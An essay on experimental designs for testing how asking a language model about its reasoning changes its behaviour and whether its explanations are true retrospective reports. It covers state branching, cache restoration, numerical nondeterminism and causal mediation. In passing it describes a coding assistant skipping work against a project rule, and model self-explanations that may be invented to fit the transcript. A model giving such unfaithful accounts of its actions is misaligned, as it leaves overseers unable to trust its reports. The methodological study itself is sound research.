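# Experimental designs for isolating the effect of asking a model about its reasoning

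## Why asking a model about its reasoning can disturb what is being measured

A language model produces text by continuing the text before it. People who build, test or use these models often ask them to explain what they did, such as why a coding assistant edited one file rather than another or why a chatbot refused a request. The question and the reply both become part of the conversation, and the model computes everything it does next from that conversation. Asking can therefore change the behaviour that the asker hoped to understand and the internal state that the reply ought to describe. To measure these changes, researchers copy the model's state just before the question, run several continuations from the copy, some with the question and some without it, and compare the results.

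In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, a developer describes a typical exchange in which a coding assistant postponed some items and cited the project's own rule against deferring work as justification. The developer asked why they wouldn't just fix the items. The assistant's reply began "You're right" and admitted a relapse into a "carry-forward pattern". The developer reports that the habit survived every remedy, but suppose the assistant had then fixed everything on the list. The developer still could not tell whether the question, or the apparent self-examination it prompted, had caused the change, because there would be only one conversation and nothing to compare it with.

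Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, wrote this kind of inference as O₁ X O₂, meaning observe, intervene, observe again. They presented it as a "bad example" and listed the things other than X that could make the two observations differ. Most of them have a counterpart in a conversation with a model. Some other event may happen between the observations. In their example, France fell during a 1940 classroom study of Nazi propaganda; in a chat, a tool might return an error message. The subject may change just because time passes, as when a pupil tires or a conversation grows longer. The first measurement may itself change the subject. The graders' standards may drift, which matters whenever a person or a second model scores the behaviour.

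Regression to the mean is easy to overlook here because people mostly ask "why?" after something odd has happened. In an invented example from Campbell and Stanley, test scores average 10 on both occasions and correlate at 0.50. Pupils who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second time, even though nobody has improved. Similarly, suppose a model ends a phone call too early in one run out of ten. If an engineer asks for reasons only after the bad run and then tries again, the model will behave well about nine times in ten even if the question has no effect.

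Campbell and Stanley accepted the before-and-after design for much work in physical laboratories, where experimenters can shut out other events. A conversation with a model can be almost as isolated. But isolation doesn't remove chance variation, and it doesn't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the reply, since the two arrive together.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the whole sequence of tokens before it at a given moment: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and any output from tools. From the context the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

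pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1. At any temperature above zero, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds that token to the context and computes new probabilities for the next one. An unlikely token, once picked, therefore affects all the text after it, and two runs from an identical prompt can diverge early and produce very different text.

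How often a model's answer changes between tries depends on the prompt. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which 44 models were each asked four times to pick any word. Of these, 27 answered "serendipity" at least once, but it made up only 41 percent of all answers, so some of those models must have also given other words. When the models had to name a tree, 94 percent of the answers were "oak".

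This kind of chance variation affects any comparison between a model that explains itself and one that does not. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three models answered survey questions about affordable housing, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. The answers differed in 20.6 to 35.3 percent of matched comparisons, depending on the model. But every answer came from an independent run at temperature 0.7, so two direct answers to the same prompt would sometimes have differed too. The percentages therefore combine the effect of explaining with random variation between runs.

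Very small additions to the context can change the probabilities of a model's answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) gave models 20 decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, using a fresh conversation each time and four samples per wording. Swapping one single-token tag, such as "right?", for another in an otherwise identical sentence shifted agreement by 25 points, according to *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. A request for reasons is much longer and usually more pointed, so it could also shift the answers being measured.

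A model turns its context into next-token probabilities by computing activations, which are long lists of numbers, at each token, layer by layer. In the usual design, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so adding a question leaves the activations over the earlier text unchanged. However, the model now predicts the next token from the activations at the end of the question instead of those at the end of the earlier text. It can still draw on the earlier activations, but they now affect the next token only through a computation that also includes the question.

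Researchers can measure a model's state both before and after the question. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes, which are simple classifiers or directions that read a concept off the activations. To build one for happiness, they had a model write replies under an instruction to act happy and again under an instruction to act sad, and took the scaled difference between the average activations. They then asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and computed the rating as the expected value over the probabilities of all ten digits, which removes the randomness of sampling a single digit. The ratings tracked the probe's reading after the question much more closely than its reading over the preceding reply, so someone who took the rating as a report on the earlier state would mostly have been measuring the later one.

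### The question, the answer and the process behind the answer

The question effect is the change that the question's text alone causes, with no informative answer in the context. In the coding case, asking why not just fix the items clearly hints that the developer wants them fixed. The assistant might well start fixing them even if its reply were deleted.

The answer effect is the further change that comes from having the model's reply in the context. Later output depends on that reply, so a model that has just admitted to a bad habit may continue differently from one that has just defended a sensible schedule. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) showed that even a Yes or No placed in the model's own previous turn shifted the odds of its answer to a different question. The effect can also depend on whose answer it appears to be. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence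 Under Criticism* (2025), models tended to stick with an initial choice, but this tendency disappeared when the experimenters attributed the choice to another model.

When a model is asked about an earlier choice, the process that produces its explanation, called the explanatory mechanism, may draw on the activations from when it made the choice. It may instead use only the visible text to compose a reason that fits, as anyone reading the transcript could. Both processes can produce the same explanation, so the wording alone does not show which one the model used.

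Discussions of asking models "why" often confuse two research aims that follow from this. One is to find out whether asking changes the model's later behavior. The other is to find out whether the answer is a true retrospective report, meaning a statement about a choice, reason or state that existed earlier. Achieving one aim provides little evidence about the other. The explanation "I fell back into the carry-forward pattern" could be invented and still improve the model's later behavior by acting as an instruction, while an accurate explanation could leave that behavior unchanged.

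*Just ask the model why*, a blog post by an engineer named Lai, describes a voice agent that kept hanging up on callers who said "thank you" before asking their question. Lai copied the full request behind one of these failures, confirmed that it reproduced the error, and asked the model "Why did you end the call?" The model pointed to an instruction about ending calls when the caller gives thanks. When Lai added a sentence saying that thanks alone do not end a call and reran the original request, the agent stayed on the line.

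Lai takes the repair as a sign that the model usually knows why it acted. The model may have known in this case, but the repair mainly shows that the new sentence works. A flat instruction not to hang up after "thank you" would probably have worked whatever had caused the error. We also can't learn anything about the effect of asking from the rerun, because Lai ran it without the question.

To test whether an explanation is true, an experimenter has to check something it implies. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses explanations that reject an option because its profile lacks some fact. The experimenter supplies the missing fact and sees whether the decision changes. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) uses prompts in which a model abandons a correct answer although nobody in the prompt has voiced an opinion. If the model then justifies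 the switch by appealing to other people or to a consensus, the reason cannot be right. Across 3,578 justifications, collected in this condition and others, the model most often offered arguments about the content of the question rather than such invented appeals. The paper concludes that self-explanations give "limited visibility into the actual source of revision". That seems fair, though a second model sorted the justifications and the paper calls the exercise exploratory. Because the experimenters asked for each justification after the answer had already changed, the exercise can test only whether the justification is true, not whether asking for it altered anything.

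### What happens when researchers question people

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. Campbell and Stanley mention a weight-control study in which the initial weigh-in might by itself cause people to lose weight. If everyone in a study takes a test beforehand, the experimenter cannot tell how the treatment would have affected people who had not taken the test.

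Richard Solomon's 1949 four-group design deals with this by randomly assigning people to four combinations of pretest and treatment. The table uses Campbell and Stanley's symbols, and the scores in its last column are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Group | Pretest | Treatment | Posttest | Example mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | O₂ | 70 |
| 2 | Yes | No | O₄ | 55 |
| 3 | No | Yes | O₅ | 60 |
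| 4 | No | No | O₆ | 50 |

The effect of the pretest alone is O₄ − O₆, or 5 points. Among people who also received the treatment it is O₂ − O₅, or 10 points. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

(O₂ − O₅) − (O₄ − O₆) = 10 − 5 = 5

In the example, the pretest made people more responsive to the treatment. An experimenter who had run only the two pretested groups would have estimated the treatment's effect at 15 points, but the effect is 10 points for people without a pretest.

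With a language model, the question about its reasons serves as the pretest and the next instruction as the treatment. Measuring the interaction between them is useful because asking "Why did you do that?" might change nothing by itself but still make a model more compliant with the next correction. Campbell and Stanley ranked Solomon's design above the ordinary pretest-posttest experiment, but they doubted that the extra information was always worth more than double the effort.

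The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that people who only speak their thoughts while doing a task perform as they would in silence. They argued that asking people to explain their thoughts can change performance, because people then have to generate information that the task did not call for. A later meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, supported this view. Thinking aloud had an effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03), whereas people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent controls. Both procedures tended to slow people down.

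The rule has exceptions. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, cite an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a reasoning test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, by an average of 11 IQ points. There was no such gain among younger adults or on other tasks.

Asking for a rating can also have an effect. *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?* summarises a meta-analysis of learners who estimated how likely they were to remember each word pair. Making these estimates improved recall of related pairs by about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.32), but did not improve recall of unrelated pairs. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that such estimates also lead people to choose more items for further study. This is perhaps the closest human parallel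 to the coding assistant, since the estimates changed a later decision rather than a test score.

Double and Birney also report that giving confidence ratings during a reasoning test helped people who already trusted their own reasoning and hurt people who did not. The effect appeared again in a follow-up experiment where participants rated how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, which had nothing to do with the test. It did not appear when the irrelevant rating avoided the word "confident". So at least part of the apparent effect of self-examination came from that one word. Experiments on models guard against this with a neutral question of similar length and form that does not ask about the model's reasoning or inner state.

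It is unclear how far the human findings apply to models, because most of them concern reports that people give during a task, while users typically question a model afterwards. Still, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought the risky choices of most conversational models closer to those of an economically rational agent. The choices of more than half of the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, stayed stable whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation. This pattern may resemble the one Ericsson and Simon described in people. Asking for an explanation may change less in a model that would have produced reasons anyway.

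Experimenters cannot return a person to the moment before a question, so the human experiments, including those using Solomon's design, compare different people and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike on average. With a model, researchers can save its state and start as many separate continuations, or branches, from that moment as they can pay for. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) does this with a guessing game in which a model is told to choose an option secretly and is then asked a series of yes/no questions. The experimenters branch off at six points in the game, asking on some branches which option the model chose and on others why it chose it. Neither question appears in the main game.

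The comparison is valid only if the agent is restored exactly to its earlier state, which takes some care when the agent runs for a long time and uses tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want researchers to measure how faithfully they have restored a state before drawing conclusions from it, and they found no earlier method that reported this measurement. The state includes the position of the random number stream. In one of their checks, all 24 cases agreed with the live run once they had restored that position too.

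## Saving a model's state and starting separate branches from it

To restore a model exactly, a researcher has to know what makes up its state. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it computes with, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. The tokens so far therefore determine the probability of every possible next token, and chance enters only when the program draws one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, by the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov, bases its experiments on this order.

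Two runs are in the same state if any text added to both would lead to the same probabilities for every reply. If h and h′ are the two histories, q is an added question and y is a reply, this means:

P(y | h, q) = P(y | h′, q) for every q and every y

Two saved states are the same if the model would respond the same way from either one to any question, including questions nobody has asked yet. In theory, identical token histories guarantee this for a model with fixed weights and no tools. Comparing replies to one question can show that two states differ, but it can't show that they are the same.

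At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. Most software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) describes using the cache as mathematically equivalent to recomputing everything. *KV-LTM* (2026), a design for giving personal assistants a long-term memory, relies on this equivalence. It stores the text of each session beside the cache and goes back to the text if the cache is lost or the model changes. An experimenter can also keep the text, and copy the cache only to avoid repeating the same computation on every branch. Some hybrid models also keep a recurrent state of fixed size, which a copy of the cache has to include.

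### When the visible text is not the whole history

Many models write out reasoning that the user never sees. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns, so it is no longer part of the state. Two runs that reasoned differently but gave the same visible reply are then in the same state. If asked about its reasoning, the model is equally likely to give any particular answer in either run.

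Baldelli and colleagues prove that a model that has only the transcript can't reliably host a game of Hangman while keeping its word secret. Suppose the transcript fits both "cake" and "cave" and the player guesses K. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the model will assign the same probabilities to each possible reply in both cases. They also describe agents that avoid this problem by keeping all their hidden reasoning from turn to turn. A saved state for one of those agents has to include that reasoning. When the branch is taken also matters, because a branch taken mid-turn still has reasoning in its context that may be gone by the user's next message.

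If the software deletes part of the cache, the text alone is no longer enough to restore the model's state. *AgentKV* (2026) saves memory during long tasks by removing cache entries and carrying the smaller cache into later turns. Rebuilding the cache from the full text would bring back the removed entries. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can drop the cache entries for particular messages. Deleting those messages from the text would not reproduce the resulting cache, because the model computed the entries for later messages while the dropped ones were still there. Each request in that system therefore lists the cache operations as well as the tokens.

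### Changes made by the provider

A company that hosts a model may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may not see. If every branch gets the same prompt, the comparison is still fair, although the result holds only for that unknown prompt. A change partway through the experiment is a bigger problem. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways a deployed model can change, including further training, storing the weights at lower precision, and edits to the system prompt. If a researcher runs the branches without a question on Tuesday and those with a question on Wednesday, any effect of an update on Tuesday night will look like an effect of the question.

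Running the arms in a random, mixed order largely prevents this mistake. The researcher can also test for updates with the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which requests a single token of output and compares the average logarithm of each token's probability over time. Individual values are noisy, but the averages can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. Using a single provider also helps. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same published weights have performed differently at different companies.

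### Small numerical differences

Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines attributes the varying replies of language models to batch size, the number of requests processed together, rather than to the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, which many people blame. A graphics processor that repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times gave exactly the same result each time, but the result could change with the batch size. A busy server uses larger batches, so other people's use of the server can change the reply to a request, even at temperature zero.

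Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much a model's accuracy at temperature zero depends on the hardware and batch size. They tested 12 configurations, combining two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. For a conventional chat model of similar size, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.71 points. Reasoning models write much longer replies, so an early rounding difference has more steps in which to grow.

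Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested the effect of rebuilding a state from its text. A 14-billion-parameter model worked on 200 difficult science questions. At a fixed point in each solution, Lorup ran one continuation from the original cache and another from a cache rebuilt by processing the same tokens in a single pass. In 16-bit arithmetic the two continuations differed on 166 questions, and on 20 of those only one reached the correct answer. Comparing total scores would not have revealed this, because the original caches gave 93 correct answers and the rebuilt ones gave 95. Repeating either method gave identical text every time, so checking only that rebuilt runs agreed with each other would not have revealed the problem either. In 32-bit arithmetic none of the 200 pairs differed.

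Lorup then swapped whole caches between the two versions. In all 24 divergent cases he tested, and in all 43 from a later version of the model, the continuation matched the version that the cache came from. So the claim that the cache only saves recomputation is true of the mathematics but only approximately true of ordinary 16-bit software. Both models came from the same family and ran on the same type of processor, so the rate of divergence may differ for other models and processors.

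This problem affects short readouts less than long ones. The branches first differed a median of 88 tokens after the branch point, and never at the first token. The scores used to choose the first token did change, however, typically by about 0.44 for the most affected token in the vocabulary. If the gap between two candidates changed by that much, a 50–50 split would become about 61–39, though most candidates' scores would change less. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest change fell to 0.0001.

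It is less certain whether these errors cancel out over many branches. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) examined positions in arithmetic solutions where the model's two most likely tokens were close in probability. It estimated how much the choice of token affected the chance of a correct answer, twice by resuming the saved state and then once by sending the text afresh. In 9 to 23 percent of cases, the two resumed runs gave different results for whether the effect was positive, negative or zero. Sending the text afresh raised this disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. But the average error was close to zero, so a mean over many such positions would hardly change.

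Chodavarapu and Xu instead found an apparently consistent direction, with cached runs more accurate than uncached runs in 8 of 9 conditions. Their uncached runs recomputed the whole text at every step, which doesn't happen when a researcher sends a transcript once. They also stopped each reply at 128 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. Matteson's result seems the better guide for branching, though all his problems came from one set of school arithmetic questions.

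One remedy is software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch size. When Matteson switched on such a mode in a popular program for running models, all three of his passes became identical. Lorup used the same mode in a later version of that program, with a larger model and different hardware. He ran each request alone and then in a pair, and got the same text on only 7 of 10 prompts. The mode is worth using, but the researcher still needs to check it by running some branches twice. Matteson recommends always reporting how often such repeats disagree, which takes little effort. Where batch-independent software is unavailable, he also recommends resuming saved states, and discloses that he develops a tool for saving them.

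Every arm has to go through the same restoration, at the same precision and batch size. Otherwise, a numerical difference between arms could be mistaken for an effect of the question. The restored state does not have to match the original run to the last digit for this comparison.

### Files, tools and outside contacts

An agent that edits files and runs programs has a state outside the model, so branches with separate conversations can still interfere with each other, for example if one deletes a file that another needs. To prevent this, each branch can be given its own copy of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works. The usual way to copy a container is to save it as a new image. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) explains that this keeps files and installed packages but loses running services, background jobs, open network connections and the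 current shell session. If the agent had started a test server, the server would no longer be running on the new branch, and the agent might spend its next steps restarting it.

Several systems copy more state. *Planarian* (2026) records both the running programs and the file system and can start new branches from the record. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) duplicates processes, files, memory and network state together, and the copies share stored data until one of them changes it. *DeltaBox* (2026) takes its snapshot while the agent is waiting for the model's reply and gives each branch a private view of the files. This timing suits an experiment on asking a model about its reasoning, because no tool call is in progress and the experimenter can either add the question next or add nothing.

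Restoring a local snapshot does not unsend an email or reverse a purchase. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, excludes the state of outside services from its checkpoints and keeps its records of outside effects when it restores an earlier checkpoint. A second branch may therefore run with outside services that the first has already changed. Experimenters can avoid this by simulating those services or by stopping each branch before it contacts them.

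When it starts a new branch, *Agent libOS* also deliberately discards actions that were waiting to run and removes permissions that have expired or that allowed only a limited number of uses. These are sensible safety rules, but they make the branch differ from the original run, which still has those actions and permissions. The control should therefore be another new branch without the question.

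### Shkolnikov's procedure

Shkolnikov avoids most of these complications by using open-weight models, short scripted conversations and no tools. The steps are clear in one of his experiments, where he asks models to count events in an equipment log.

1. The program writes the entire transcript, including the model's side. A standing instruction tells the model to answer from the log alone. The user's message presents twenty log entries, and the reply is the word "Understood", which the program inserts without running the model.
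2. The program puts the transcript into the model's own chat format, has the model process it, and captures the resulting state.
3. For each readout, it restores a fresh copy of that state.
4. It appends one question, such as whether more than four entries record something going offline.
5. It appends each candidate reply, here "Yes" or "No", and reads the probability the model gives it. The model does not write anything.
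6. It repeats some restorations to see whether the results agree, and checks that no branch has altered another.

Because the transcript is scripted, there is no earlier live run for the restored state to differ from. However, the model never generated the words in its own turn. To study why an agent made a particular mistake, researchers would have to capture the state from the run in which the mistake happened, which brings back the numerical problems.

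The isolation check matters because software often extends a cache in place. If two branches share a copy, the second starts from a history that already contains the first one's question. Lorup's program rejects any copy that shares memory with the original or differs from it in value. A simple behavioural test is to score question A, then question B, then A again, restoring the saved state before each question. The two scores for A should be identical if the batch size has not changed. Shkolnikov reports that he validated restoration and isolation mechanically, and refers readers to his public code repository for the detailed results.

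If a candidate reply is longer than one token, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the token that ends the reply:

P(c | h, q) = P(c₁ | h, q) × P(c₂ | h, q, c₁) × … × P(end | h, q, c)

The ending matters because different replies can start with the same word. Suppose the candidates are "No" and "No idea", and the model begins with "No" 30 percent of the time. After "No", it stops 50 percent of the time and continues with "idea" 40 percent of the time, always stopping after "idea". The complete reply "No" then has a probability of 0.15, and "No idea" has a probability of 0.12. Without the ending, "No" would be assigned the full 0.30, which includes replies that mean something else.

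In his later experiments, Shkolnikov turns the probabilities of a false reply F and a true reply T into a share:

share of F = P(F) / (P(F) + P(T))

He also records the sum P(F) + P(T). If the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.18, the false reply's share is 25 percent, but the model would say something else 76 percent of the time. A question that pushed the model towards a third kind of reply could leave the share unchanged. He therefore compares shares between conditions and does not interpret any single share by itself.

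### Branching through a text-only interface

A researcher without access to the model's internals can send the complete transcript with every request and add the question on only some branches. This is equivalent in principle to saving the state and branching from it, because the token history determines the state. The method works best if the interface accepts scripted text in the model's own turn, and the researcher must turn off any feature that carries memories between conversations.

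A researcher who reaches a model through a provider's interface can't confirm that the weights and system prompt stayed the same, and can't restore hidden reasoning that the provider never returned. The server may also rebuild the cache or reuse an old one without notice, so the exact sequence of numerical operations is unknown. Fixing the random seed does not solve this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that differences were rare but still appeared across thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's interface, mostly at a small number of token positions. Many interfaces also return no probabilities, or only those of a few leading tokens, which may rule out scoring candidate replies. The researcher can still send the same request repeatedly to measure how much the replies vary when the question stays the same.

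A better option for people who can run an open-weight model on their own computer is to save a conversation's cache and load it again. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) notes that llama.cpp, a free program for running such models, already supports this.

### Probabilities and sampled replies

Reading a model's probabilities and sampling its replies can give quite different results for the same state. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the log shows whether each answer is true, and he varied the difficulty by changing how far the true count was from the number in the question. He tested 480 states on each of two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Sampling could produce the false answer in only 123 of the 480 states for Gemma and 31 for Qwen, and in those states about one sampled reply in five was false.

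The model could not give the false answer elsewhere because samplers usually discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 0.95. If "Yes" is the true answer and has a probability of 0.96, the sampler keeps only "Yes" and never returns "No". If the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.94, the sampler keeps both, and "No" appears in 6 percent of replies.

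The discarding rule can distort a measurement of the question effect. Suppose a request for reasons raises the probability of "No" from 0.01 to 0.04. A researcher who counts sampled replies will see no change, however many branches they run. If a different request raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.06, the share of "No" replies will go from zero to 6 percent, although the shift was smaller. A researcher who has to sample can avoid the distortion by switching off the rule, if the interface allows it.

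Sampling can also produce a false statement that the model ranked below the true one. Shkolnikov showed this by letting an external random selector choose between the two fixed answers on the same captured states. It returned the false one about 53 percent of the time, even though the model ranked the true one higher in most of those states. Someone reading only the transcripts could mistake those selections for the model's preference. Likewise, a single sampled answer to a "why" question may be an explanation that the model rarely gives.

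Probability readouts avoid this problem, but they only work when the researcher can list the possible replies in advance. Nobody can list every way a coding assistant might continue its work after explaining itself, so experiments on later behaviour need enough sampled branches to average out random variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and error bars over several sampled runs, or using 32-bit arithmetic if there is only one run at temperature zero.

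The equipment-log result comes from a preprint by a single author who wrote the experimental code with AI assistance. He registered the design before collecting the data, reports no departures from it and has published the code. The counts of 123 and 31 depend on his choice of sampler, models and counting questions. Sampling rules can hide a change in probability regardless of the experiment's results, because this follows from how the rules work.

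## The comparison arms and what their differences estimate

The arms of the experiment start from the same saved state and differ in the text added before the model continues. Suppose a coding agent has announced that it will repair one module before touching anything else, and a researcher wants to know whether asking "Why did you choose this plan?" makes the agent more likely to keep to it. The researcher can test this by comparing an arm that includes the question and the agent's reply with one that includes neither. To find out whether the question or the reply made the difference, the researcher also needs some of the other arms in this table.

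| Arm | Text added to the saved state | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No question | Nothing | Y(none, none) |
| Neutral question | A similar question that does not ask about reasoning, then a placeholder reply | Y(neutral, placeholder) |
| Reasoning question | "Why did you choose this plan?", then the same placeholder | Y(why, placeholder) |
| Question and explanation | The reasoning question, then the model's own answer | Y(why, own) |
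| Explanation alone | The text of that answer without the question | Y(none, own) |
| Transplanted reply | The reasoning question, then a reply from another run or another model | Y(why, transplant) |

Y is the outcome the researcher measures afterwards. Here, Y is 1 if the agent keeps its plan and 0 if the agent drops it, so the average of Y over many branches is the fraction in which the agent keeps its plan. The words in brackets describe the question and answer in the context at that point.

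### Choosing the text

A chat model stops after answering a question and waits for the user, so the researcher has to send another message to make it continue. If only the branches with a question receive that message, its effect will be mixed up with the effect of the question. All arms should therefore end with the same next message. In a related design, Martorell and Bianchi's study of happiness ratings compared the model's activations at the start of its answer to the rating question with those at the start of its reply to the real next message, so that a user message came just before both measurements.

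Their neutral questions were about the length or formality of the model's last response. The choice of neutral question is less obvious for the coding agent. "How many files does the plan mention?" draws attention to the plan, and that alone might help the agent keep to it. This question is the better control for isolating the request for reasons, because it and the request both mention the plan. An unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", would show the effect of any interruption.

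A placeholder also introduces differences of its own. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" to measure how much those replies affected its final answer. This also shortened the conversation, so they tried a second version that repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply. Across 264 conversations, the two versions had almost the same effect, which suggests that length mattered little. But the researchers admit that the repeated word is itself strange text.

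Even one "Acknowledged" is an odd reply to a "why" question, because it seems to ignore what the user asked. The model may then behave differently because the exchange went badly. The arm with a neutral question and the same placeholder is almost equally odd, so subtracting it removes much of this problem. Trying several placeholders would show how much remains.

In the explanation-alone arm, the experimenter must decide where to put the explanation. Adding it to the end of the model's previous message makes it look as if the model volunteered it. Some answers also make little sense without the question, such as "Because the tests depend on it" in reply to "Why?"

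Transplanted replies let the researcher control what the answer contains. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used them in conversations about mental health. The experimenters found the first seriously worrying message from a chatbot, had another model rewrite it to be safer, and kept everything before it unchanged. They then scored the chatbot's later messages in both versions of the conversation and tested whether the difference between them changed over the following turns.

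A transplant can also test whether an explanation has to be about the right plan. *PresenceBench* (2026), which measures whether models adapt to a description of the user's state, includes arms with a coherent description of the wrong state. If the wrong description improved the responses as much as the right one, the improvement would come from extra structured text in the prompt. The equivalent for the coding agent is an explanation taken from a run with a different plan.

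### Splitting the total effect

The total effect of the exchange is the difference between having both the question and the explanation and having neither:

total effect = Y(why, own) − Y(none, none)

Adding and subtracting Y(why, placeholder) splits it into the question effect and the answer effect:

question effect = Y(why, placeholder) − Y(none, none)

answer effect = Y(why, own) − Y(why, placeholder)

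These add up to the total whatever the model does. The neutral arm splits the question effect further. Y(neutral, placeholder) − Y(none, none) is the effect of an interruption of this kind, and Y(why, placeholder) − Y(neutral, placeholder) is what asking about reasoning adds to it.

However, the researcher could just as well start by adding the explanation:

total effect = [Y(none, own) − Y(none, none)] + [Y(why, own) − Y(none, own)]

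The first bracket is the effect of the explanation alone, and the second is the effect of the question when the explanation is already there. These also add up to the total, but they need not equal the answer effect and question effect defined above. The gap between the two versions is the interaction:

interaction = Y(why, own) − Y(why, placeholder) − Y(none, own) + Y(none, none)

The layout follows the Solomon four-group design, with the question in place of the pretest and the explanation in place of the treatment. One cell is approximate because it uses Y(none, none) instead of a branch that has the placeholder but no question. A cautious researcher can add that branch as a seventh arm.

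When the interaction is large, no single figure gives the answer's share of the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie about a drug that first activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins would do anything alone, yet the treatment works. Similarly, the question with a placeholder answer might change nothing, and the sentence "Because the tests depend on it" might change nothing without the question, while together they keep the agent on its plan. If the question and answer were then added one at a time, the whole effect would be credited to whichever came second.

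### Direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists have a well-developed theory for this kind of problem, called causal mediation analysis. They use it to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of estimating what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks runs through a pathway that does not involve high blood pressure. In 1992 Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" of quitting as the effect it would have if blood pressure stayed at the level it would have had with continued smoking. Adding the "total indirect effect", which runs through blood pressure, gives the whole effect. Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect the natural direct effect.

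With a language model, the question is the treatment and the answer is the mediator, so the question effect defined above is a pure direct effect and the answer effect is a total indirect effect. Subtracting in the reverse order gives a pure indirect effect, which is the effect of the answer alone, and a total direct effect, which is the effect of the question once the answer is present. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) shows both orders of subtraction.

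An experimenter can ask a model a question and then put a placeholder where its answer would go. Medical researchers can't run the equivalent condition on people. For example, they can't make someone quit smoking and then give them the blood pressure they would have had as a smoker, so they have to estimate that outcome under assumptions they can't fully check.

The untreated value of the mediator is also known in advance, because a model that receives no question gives no answer. This makes the bookkeeping simpler. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a scheme by Tyler VanderWeele that divides a total effect into four parts, two of them interactions. One of those, the reference interaction, is zero if the mediator's untreated value equals the fixed value chosen for comparison. That condition holds here as long as the placeholder counts as no answer, which leaves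 three parts:

total effect = question effect + effect of the explanation alone + interaction

Reporting these three numbers is better than choosing an order and presenting its split as the only one.

### The model's answer varies between branches

Because the model samples its answer, Y(why, own) is an average over the explanations it tends to give. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) similarly defines the natural direct effect with a mediator drawn at random from its baseline distribution. The researcher can sample several explanations from each state and paste those same texts into the explanation-alone arm, so that both arms average over the same set.

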